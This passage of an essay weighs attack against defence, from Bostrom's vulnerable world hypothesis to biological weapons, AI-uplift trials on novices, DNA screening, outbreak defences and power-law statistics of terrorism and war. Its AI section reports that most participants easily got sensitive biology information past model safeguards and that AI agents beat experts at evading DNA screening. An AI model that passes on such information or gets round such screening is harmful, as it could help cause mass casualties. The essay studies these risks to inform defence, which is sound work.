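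In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. He believed that nobody should be born, a view close to that of the people Torres describes who would end suffering by ending life. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and prosecutors accused another man of supplying him with materials.

In February 2026 an attacker shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous year over messages about violence, but had not told the police, because it judged that the messages did not show an imminent threat. Whether or not the chatbot contributed to the attack, the company's records could have served as a warning.

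None of these attacks killed more people than attackers had managed without AI. The evidence is limited, because nobody can rerun an attack without the chatbot, and police usually learn of the conversations only when they search a suspect's devices. People who gave up after a chatbot refused to help them would leave no trace. Advice on bombs and guns may also be a poor test, since that information was already easy to find. A chatbot could help more with a weapon that requires rare expertise.

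### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his thought experiment, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anybody can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without giving them a reason, and that would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, some of the unemployed physicists would work out why. Foreign scientists would also make the discovery independently. After the first cities were destroyed, a government might confiscate all the glass and batteries it could find and send police into people's homes. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version,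 society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

He generalises this into the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
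- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need cooperation between states.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

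An attack that does more damage can devastate civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation. "Easy nukes" would also do so, because hundreds of people might each destroy a city, though no one person could devastate civilisation alone.

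Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. He gives no data for this, and the attacks in the table don't show whether he is right, because none of those attackers had a weapon that could destroy a city.

Bostrom's hypothesis also covers dangers that don't depend on a malicious person or small group. States might face strong incentives to strike first, billions of ordinary people might each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, or an experiment might go wrong unexpectedly. In his notes on Bostrom's paper, Nielsen (2023) calls the alternative view the "Friendly World Hypothesis".

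### Surveillance, world government and the objections

Bostrom thinks stopping technology altogether would be close to impossible and a disaster in itself. He favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research. He says a general defence would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would deal with states that refuse to police their own people, because one such state would be enough to cause a disaster.

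Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could protect tyrants from rebellion and that a world government might never allow a better one to replace it. He leaves the overall judgement open. But he doubts that the world could wait until the danger was clear before building such a system, since building it would take years and a dangerous discovery could spread in days.

Tabarrok replies in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that the proposed world government is itself a catastrophic risk. States have come closest to causing destruction on Bostrom's scale. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent and hold back any invention that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want nuclear weapons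 and powerful AI for itself. Tabarrok also does not expect it to use its powers wisely, since governments today often subsidise harms they could prevent.

A commenter on the essay objects that Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's certainty. Bostrom calls universal monitoring necessary only if a single misuse could kill billions, and he treats the case for it as one consideration among others. We also can't infer from Tabarrok's history what individuals would do with the same power as states, because states committed the worst killings when only they had the means.

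Tabarrok instead proposes faster progress. A dangerous technology may have an antidote, as a germ may have a vaccine, and the sooner the antidote arrives, the shorter the period of danger. This works if the delay comes from research. It works less well if people also have to manufacture the antidote and distribute it to everyone, and it fails if a weapon has no antidote or does its damage before one exists.

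Another option is to reduce the number of people who want such destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a future weapon might need just one willing user. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, answers that the residual is not a fixed set of people and that we should ask what creates it. He suspects that totalitarianism creates much of it. If he is right, a surveillance state could produce more of the people it was built to catch. His main example is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth, but a novel is weak evidence for how real people turn to violence.

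Tabarrok and Bostrom are much closer on narrow controls. Tabarrok accepts that international agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that somewhat more policing of specific dangerous technologies could help. Bostrom also supports such measures but thinks they cover only some of the dangers. Inspectors can monitor uranium enrichment plants because there are so few, but they could not monitor every house if people could make nuclear weapons with household items such as glass and a battery.

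## Biological weapons and the limits of defence

Unlike Szilard's imaginary home-made nuclear bomb, diseases that kill millions are real. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to about 15 million more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, roughly 5,000 times the toll of September 11. Anyone who could start an outbreak on that scale could kill far more people than any bomber or gunman has so far.

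### Why contagion matters

A bomber who wants to kill twice as many people needs roughly twice as many bombs. Someone who releases a contagious disease causes only the first infections, and those victims unknowingly spread it to others. If ten people are infected at the start and the total number of cases doubles 20 times, about ten million people will have caught the disease. An attacker who works ten times as hard and infects a hundred people at the start reaches ten million only three or four doublings sooner.

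Biology is the strongest case for the destructive-reach argument because the size of a contagious outbreak hardly depends on the attacker's effort, while the defender has to protect whole populations. Germs and toxins that rarely pass between people harm few beyond those the attacker exposes. Nearly all known terrorist attempts have used such agents, so past attempts are a poor guide to what a contagious agent would do.

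Biology clearly meets two of the four conditions under which equal growth eventually favours the defender, because an attacker has something to gain when people are unprotected, and an attack that infects nobody fails. For some diseases, full protection also stops the attack wherever the defender provides it. Vaccination, for example, worked well enough to eradicate natural smallpox by 1980.

The condition that the defender can protect every point is difficult to meet. If a point is one person's vulnerability to one disease, every new disease adds eight billion points. If each vaccine works against only one disease, vaccination may never catch up, much as programmers may introduce new software flaws faster than anyone fixes the old ones.

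Contagion does help the defender in one way. An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would normally infect *R* others and people mix evenly, it is enough to protect this share of the population completely:

1 − 1/*R*

To stop an outbreak growing, the defender must protect two thirds of people when *R* is 3 and 93 per cent when *R* is 15. The rest can go unprotected, but falling even slightly short of that share lets the outbreak keep growing.

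Defences that work against many diseases at once also change the number of points a defender must protect. With air filters, those points are rooms, and a new airborne germ does not add more rooms. A defender may therefore be able to protect every point, but probably only with this kind of defence.

### RAND's five asymmetries

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, compared the two sides in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). Their study is qualitative and describes broad differences between attackers and defenders. A summary on the blog of the data scientist Stephen Turner, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), lists five:

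| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A released germ multiplies on its own | Vaccines need research, trials, approval, manufacture and delivery |
| Cost | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars for one agent | Billions for vaccines, stockpiles and staff, year after year |
| Choice | Picks one agent, one time and one place | Must prepare for over 1,500 known human pathogens, everywhere |
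| Failure | Can try again | A single failure could be catastrophic |
| Resources | Must work in secret | Has more money, better laboratories and open science |

The first four favour the attacker and the last favours the defender. Aveggio and colleagues conclude that attackers have a distinct advantage, and that the defender's one advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

The five differences are not equally important, so a score of four to one does not measure the size of the advantage. The last difference may so far have outweighed the other four, since an attacker without the skill to make a working weapon cannot benefit from them. The cost comparison also leaves out the natural disease that the defender's spending on vaccines and clean air prevents, and a single failure is catastrophic only if the agent spreads.

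### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had most of what a terrorist group could want. US Senate staff who investigated it in 1995 estimated its assets at about $1 billion. It recruited science graduates, and the police mostly left it alone because it had legal status as a religion.

After failing to win influence through elections, the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* reports that members made large amounts of botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. By 1992 they had turned to anthrax, and in 1993 they released it over a neighbourhood. Residents complained about the smell, and some pets and birds died, but no people were harmed.

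The cult did better with chemistry. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people and injured thousands.

In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues tried to explain the difference by interviewing senior members of the group, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). When the first edition came out, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe but that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Researchers call such skill *tacit knowledge*, meaning know-how that people learn by practice and rarely write down, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready.

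The cult may also have failed because of who ran its programmes. Seiichi Endo, who headed its biological work, had trained with viruses, not bacteria, and the cult's guru, Shoko Asahara, chose programme leaders for loyalty as much as skill. A better-run group with the same money might have succeeded.

Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. It switched weapons instead, which is a form of displacement. The difficulty of biological weapons probably still saved lives, because the sarin it turned to does not spread from person to person.

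Bleek knows of only one other attempt outside governments to make such a weapon and spread it through the air, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for decades, though he died before any trial and some scientists doubt the finding. If the FBI was right, one experienced scientist made and spread a working biological weapon by himself, which a rich cult had tried and failed to do.

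After the Tokyo attack, several public figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those forecasts about 25 years later, no such attack with a biological weapon had happened. Montague (2023) argues that only malicious people with very large resources could make a high-consequence agent, and that fears about the many amateurs with access to biotechnology are therefore misplaced.

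Nobody knows how many Americans could misuse the genetic code of viruses. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two expert estimates, one in the tens of thousands and the other below a hundred. If 30,000 have the ability, and we use Bostrom's figure of one person in a million for the will, the expected number of Americans with both is 0.03, provided ability and will are independent. If AI gave the ability to a tenth of the country, the expected number would be 34.

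### Trials of AI help for novices

Researchers are now running experiments to test whether AI can help people plan biological attacks. In an early experiment, RAND (2024) had teams plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, with no teacher,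 to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). At growing cells, 69 per cent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

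So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rates, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

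Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as we would expect if watching someone's hands teaches more than reading. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a less reassuring explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Wrong advice was therefore an obstacle alongside a lack of practical skill, and it is one that better models can fix.

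AI helped far more with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of hard biology problems. Ten people with no science background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 with technical backgrounds did one or the other. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet. With AI, they also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. About 90 per cent of participants had little trouble getting sensitive information past the safeguards.

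The results of the two trials are compatible. A novice with AI can answer many more questions about a virus than a novice without it, but in 2025 answering such questions was only a small part of making a virus.

#### How developers and critics read the evidence

AI companies have mostly been cautious. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic ran its own trials on acquiring biological weapons and found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the trial's design.

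Sceptics can point to the laboratory result as evidence that written tests exaggerate the danger. But Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide a motivated user. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which people can learn. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier than a real attempt, but they had only eight weeks, compared with Aum's five years.

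#### What stronger models change

The models in both trials are well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, including on choices that the older models had got wrong in the trial. This removes one cause of the novices' failures, but only another laboratory trial could show how much more often novices would succeed with the newer models.

Developers have also begun to test whether a model could direct the laboratory work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which OpenAI's model had to carry out a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms. If robots did the physical work, an attacker would need much less hands-on laboratory skill.

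Better models may give even more help to people who already have the skill. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked them, though no law required it to. Company safeguards also do not cover the specialised biology programs that anyone can download. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 of the most advanced and rated 13 as a high priority for controls. Many of the riskiest were fully open source.

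Still, the lead researcher on a RAND plan for preventing such attacks said in August 2026 that most of the dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed" (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

### Stopping an attack before it starts

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to specification. These companies can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, have an expert review any match and verify who the customer is. There are few such companies, so monitoring them is more like inspecting uranium plants than watching every house.

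Screening a DNA order costs little, but a company that pays for it can lose customers to one that does not. An attacker may need only one careless supplier, which is a reason to make screening compulsory everywhere. Gounder lists DNA screening among the gaps in American rules.

Screening software also needs repair as AI improves. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported finding a weakness in screening programs and working with the suppliers to fix most of it before publishing. But the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that AI agents have beaten the median expert on a test of evading screening. Screening also does little against someone like Ivins, whose job gave him a legitimate reason to have dangerous material.

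Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues hope that strong defences would also discourage attackers by making success less likely (*Deterrence by Resilience*, Belfer Center, Harvard, 2026). That should work on a government looking for a military advantage, but it is less likely to work on a group like Aum, which kept trying after years of failure.

### Buying time during an outbreak

If prevention fails, the result depends on whether the defence can outrun the disease. Suppose 100 people are infected at first. If nothing slows the spread, the time until 1 per cent of the world has caught the disease is:

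| Cases double every | Days until 80 million cases |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 |
| 7 days | 137 |
| 14 days | 275 |

Covid vaccines took longer than any of these. A Western country first approved a fully tested vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and about half the world's people had received a dose by late 2021. The delay came from trials, approval, manufacture and delivery rather than design. War on the Rocks (2026) explains that scientists can design an mRNA vaccine, which gives the body instructions for making a protein that trains the immune system, within hours of learning a germ's sequence.

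The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the wait for a vaccine to 100 days. That would still be too late for the fastest outbreak in the table, but soon enough to help with the other two. Political decisions can also delay vaccines. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

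#### Early detection

Work on a vaccine cannot start until somebody notices the disease. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 30 days earlier is about a thousandth of the size.

Some diseases spread widely before anyone looks ill, as HIV did for decades. To catch such diseases early, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) proposes reading the genetic material in aircraft waste at ten major international airports, along with daily nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Computers would look for unfamiliar germs as well as known ones. This would require reading 145 billion short pieces of genetic material a day from the waste alone.

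Governments still have to act on the warning such a system gives. The World Health Organization declared Covid an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments waited until mid-March to order people to stay at home.

#### Masks and clean air

Until a vaccine arrives, the aim is to prevent exposure to the germ. For a fast, deadly airborne disease, Patel and colleagues recommend that the United States stockpile enough reusable rubber respirators for everyone who keeps food, water, power and health care going, and enough air cleaners for their workplaces. They think a single government could afford this. At an illustrative price of $30 each, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $1.5 billion. By comparison, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States $16 trillion.

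Existing respirator stockpiles are much too small. ALLFED, a group that studies how people would survive global disasters, finds that vital workers in the United States would need far more respirators than the country could quickly supply. Most other countries would be worse off, because China and the United States make most of the world's respirators and would probably keep them in a crisis.

Cleaning indoor air protects people even when they wear no mask. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light, installed on a very large scale, would together cut the spread of a disease as contagious as measles by 68 per cent. Each case would then infect 4.8 people instead of 15, so the outbreak would still grow. Adding two more measures, each as effective as the air cleaning, would lower the figure to 1.5 and then 0.5, and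 the outbreak would die out. For a disease that normally passes from each person to 2.5 others, air cleaning alone would be enough if it worked equally well. The main obstacles are cost and the lack of clear standards for germs in indoor air.

The hardest scenario Patel and colleagues consider is a germ that lives and multiplies in the environment. People might then need sealed shelters with filtered air. For now, Patel and colleagues recommend building and testing prototypes.

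The analysis assumes a germ close to the worst possible and a response close to the best, in which officials act quickly and the public does as they ask. Covid was less dangerous than that germ, and the response to it was worse than the one assumed. The analysis is good evidence that physical protection could work, but it provides little evidence about whether governments would have it ready.

### Whether progress could favour the defender

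Amodei believes attackers have the advantage in biology because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise every part of the response. But he accepts that future technology could shift the balance towards defence, and he wants AI to help develop that technology. If AI shortened vaccine development from a year to weeks, and cheap sensors detected outbreaks early, the attacker would lose much of the advantage in speed.

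The obvious objection is that many agents would need many countermeasures. At $1 billion each, vaccines for all 1,500 known human pathogens would cost $1.5 trillion, and possibly none would work against an altered pathogen. An attacker could also release several pathogens at once, and a health service that can run one emergency vaccination campaign may not be able to run several at the same time.

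This objection is strong against a stockpile of finished vaccines. It is weaker against a factory that can switch to a new mRNA vaccine once scientists know the pathogen's genetic sequence, though each vaccine still has to be tested and delivered. It barely applies to respirators and air filters, which remove airborne particles whatever germ they carry. Turner's summary of the RAND study recommends such broad defences, along with *differential technology development*, which means advancing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.

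*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that people worried about catastrophe already rely too much on the idea of an offense-defense balance. Speeding up defensive technology can create its own risks and, according to the essay, would probably do little to stop great powers from using biological weapons. The essay recommends more work on political institutions that investigate threats and keep allies together.

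Broad defences depend on those institutions anyway. A factory can make vaccines after an attack, but governments have to buy respirators and install air-cleaning equipment in advance, possibly by decades, and an attacker can wait until the stockpiled respirators have expired.

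## Adding together common small harms and rare large ones

The share of homes burgled in England and Wales fell by more than two thirds between 1993 and 2012, while the number of people who could start an epidemic has probably grown. To say whether people are safer overall, we have to measure both kinds of harm on the same scale.

The usual way is to calculate *expected harm*, which is the average harm per year over a very long run. For each kind of harm, we multiply its frequency, *f*, by its severity, *s*, and then add up the results:

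Expected harm = *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + …

For a very rare event, *f* is practically the same as the chance that it happens in a given year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country suffers 100 units of ordinary harm a year from theft, fraud and assault. It also risks a disaster that would do 100,000 units of harm. As people and their tools become more capable, ordinary harm halves and the disaster becomes ten times as likely.

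| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm per year | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of the disaster per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm from the disaster | 10 | 100 |
| Total expected harm | 110 | 150 |

Expected harm has risen by more than a third, but in 999 of every 1,000 years, people see only the improvement. Both the harder-targets argument and the destructive-reach argument hold in this country.

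The total depends on both how much ordinary harm there was to remove and how fast the danger grows. Here the disaster could become six times as likely before the added risk cancelled the fall in ordinary harm. If the country had started with 1,000 units of ordinary harm and halved that, the same tenfold rise in the chance of disaster would still have left total harm at 600 units, down from 1,010.

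The people of this country would learn very little about the yearly risk from a century without a disaster. Such a century has a 99 per cent chance if the risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 90 per cent chance if it is 1 in 1,000. They would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to rule out the higher figure with 95 per cent confidence, and their technology would change in that time. They would do better to look at what determines the risk, such as who can get the tools and how well the defences work. Rees compares the problem to finance, where one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains.

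The sum treats one disaster of 100,000 units as being as bad as 1,000 years of ordinary harm at 100 units a year. This may understate the disaster's harm. Clauset, Walter and colleagues argue in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) that a war that kills 500,000 people is probably worse than a number of smaller wars, because its indirect effects spread further.

### How access multiplies the risk

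A disaster can become ten times as likely without anyone becoming more malicious, if ten times as many people get the means to cause it. Suppose everyone with access to some dangerous tool has a 0.1 per cent chance of using it in a given year. The formula for Schneier's argument about large groups, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, then gives:

| People with access | Chance of at least one act in a year | Expected number of acts |
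|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% | 10 |

The chance of at least one act levels off near certainty, but the expected number of acts keeps growing in proportion to access.

The science writer Matt Ridley recounts that when Rees offered his bet on a biological catastrophe, he predicted that by 2020 "thousands – even millions – of people" would be able to cause one. With a million such people, the yearly chance of an attack stays below 1 per cent only if each person's chance of attacking averages less than about one in a hundred million, which is too small for any background check to measure.

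The average will probably also change as access spreads. The first hundred users of a tool may be scientists vetted by their employers, while the next hundred thousand may need only a credit card to get access.

Attackers copy one another, join the same groups and react to the same events, but the formula assumes that they decide independently. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to 100 groups of ten, and each group acts together or not at all. The chance of any act in a year drops from 63 to 10 per cent, but ten people act whenever a group does, so the expected number of acts is still one. Clustering makes quiet periods longer and bad years worse, so a quiet period is even weaker evidence that the risk is low.

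Dependence between attacks can also help. If the first attack leads governments to cut off access, fewer attacks will follow, although this helps little if the first attack is the catastrophe.

Our estimate may also be wrong for everyone at once. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 0.2 per cent for each of the 1,000 people or zero for all of them. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one attack falls to 43 per cent, because half the time nobody would ever attack. A single year without an attack would then raise the probability that nobody is willing from 50 to 88 per cent. How much we can learn from a period without attacks therefore depends on how high the risk would be if it were not zero.

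### Heavy tails

The invented country faces only one size of disaster, but real attacks range from one death to thousands. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied a database of terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2006 in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007). The 9,101 deadly attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each, and the deadliest, at the World Trade Center, killed 2,749.

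Among attacks that killed at least 12 people, the frequency of an attack that kills *x* people was proportional to

*x*^−α, with α = 2.38

This is a *power law*. With this exponent, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 24 times as rare. That decline is slow compared with most familiar quantities, such as height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Such a distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total.

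The mean is finite only if the exponent α is above 2, and the variance, which measures how widely the sizes spread, is finite only if α is above 3. For terrorist attacks, α is 2.38, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. In practice, the average is fairly steady but the spread depends on a handful of events. Without the attack on the World Trade Center, the mean would fall only from 4.35 to about 4.05 deaths, but the standard deviation would fall from 32 to 13.

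When α is 2 or less, even the average never settles, because each new record is large enough to move it. Nothing can kill more people than there are, of course, so the true average is always finite. The question is how much the limit matters. If the smallest event kills one person and sizes follow a power law up to some maximum, the average death toll is:

| Largest possible event | Average if α = 2.38 | Average if α = 1.5 |
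|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 3.5 | 100 |
| 1 million deaths | 3.6 | 1,000 |
| 8 billion deaths | 3.6 | about 89,000 |

For attacks by individuals and small groups, the upper limit on deaths is the attackers' destructive reach. With the exponent for terrorism as a whole, raising that limit from 10,000 deaths to everyone alive would hardly change the average death toll per attack, but with an exponent of 1.5 it would make the average almost 900 times as high.

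Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks, counting the injured as well as the dead, against 2.4 for guns and 2.6 for knives. But they had only 19 chemical and biological attacks, and the casualty figure for the largest, in Tokyo, was too high. The low exponent is a reason to take contagious weapons seriously, but it is not an estimate of the harm they would do.

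Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, accounted for the limit that the world's population places on deaths in war. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years and scaled the deaths to today's population. The tail was so heavy that the mean appeared to be infinite, so they transformed the data to remove the upper limit, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. For conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, they estimated a true average of about 37 million, roughly twice the average in the historical record. The historical average is too low because the largest possible wars have not happened yet.

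Terrorism did not become more severe over the period Clauset and colleagues studied. The worst attacks came about every seven days between 1977 and 1997 and about every five days from 1998 to 2006, a difference well within the usual variation. The number of smaller attacks grew. This counts against the idea that attackers' greater capacity for destruction was already raising the toll, though the data stop in 2006.

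They also compared the 30 mostly rich countries of the OECD with the rest of the world. The OECD countries suffered only 11 per cent of the attacks, but their tail was heavier, with an exponent of 2.02 compared with 2.51 elsewhere. We would expect this if capable societies prevented small attacks better than large ones. Politics may explain it equally well, since eight of the 30 countries had 84 per cent of the OECD attacks. A single exponent may also combine very different conflicts. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), the power law held for each type of weapon but not within each region of the world.

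### Whether war has declined

Pinker's critics use the same statistics to challenge part of his argument that violence has declined. Great powers and developed countries have fought one another far less since 1945, a period historians call the Long Peace. Pinker and his critics disagree about whether war became less likely or the world was lucky.

Cirillo and Taleb find that wars with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, with wide variation. Several decades without one are therefore too few to show that such wars have become less likely. Cirillo and Taleb add that the data do not show that they have become more likely either.

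Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the idea on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The death tolls of the larger wars follow a power law with an exponent of 1.53. Ten wars from the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many alternative histories in which wars began in the same years but their sizes were drawn at random from the whole record, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. In 62 per cent of these histories, some period was at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The Long Peace would have to last about another century to be distinguishable from chance.

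If the pattern of how often wars happen and how deadly they are stayed the same, there would be a 43 per cent chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within any hundred years. But Clauset accepts that 95 wars are too few to rule out a modest change in that pattern.

Researchers looking for a date when the pattern changed have tended to find one. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and 1994. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change for the better. *Pi-Change* (2026) puts the changes at 1913 and 1946, but its method favoured dates near the start of each world war, and its data end in 2007.

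The choice of unit also affects whether war appears to have declined. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* describes a study by Spagat and van Weezel that found a decline from 1950 only in deaths per head of world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Deaths per head are the right measure of one person's risk of dying in a war, but a poor guide to how large the next war could be, which is what matters for rare disasters.

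In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Taleb, Pinker says that the Long Peace is a fact about the past and not a forecast. He also relies on evidence other than death counts, such as shorter military service, lower military spending relative to GDP and the near disappearance of conquest. This is a fair reply, because a model that contains only the dates and sizes of wars leaves out such evidence. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagrees with Pinker and, according to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, thinks that the process of escalation behind the world wars has not changed and that luck could explain any apparent decline in war.

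Some of Pinker's evidence has weakened since he wrote. He thought a Russian invasion of Europe had become less likely, though he may not have had Ukraine in mind. *UCDP* (2026), a summary of the latest figures from Uppsala University's conflict database, reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year.

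Neither a few bad years nor quiet decades can settle whether war is in long-term decline. Small wars between states matter because they can grow. Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied escalation and found that a conflict is about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as to become ten times less deadly. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they are very large, while wars between states can keep escalating.

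### How the Rees–Pinker bet ended

Ridley reports that Rees and Pinker postponed their bet in 2021 because the origin of Covid-19 was disputed, and agreed in 2022 on a rule for settling it. Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not.

The forecasting site Metaculus (2020) resolved the question used for the bet as "No", so Pinker won under the rule. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, had already conceded that winning would not settle the science. He told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 per cent, so he expected to win even though he thought the event he had bet against had probably happened.

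The origin is still disputed. DW reported that, weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged a leak more likely, but the CIA is not a health agency. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* describes a more recent poll in which superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, still favoured a natural origin.

Even a clear result would have settled little about the wider argument. Suppose Rees had put the chance of such an event at 50 per cent and Pinker had put it at 5 per cent. A period with no such event would have been only about twice as likely on Pinker's view as on Rees's. And if Covid did escape from a laboratory, it did so by accident, so it wouldn't be evidence of how many people want to start a pandemic.

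### Distrust of tiny probabilities

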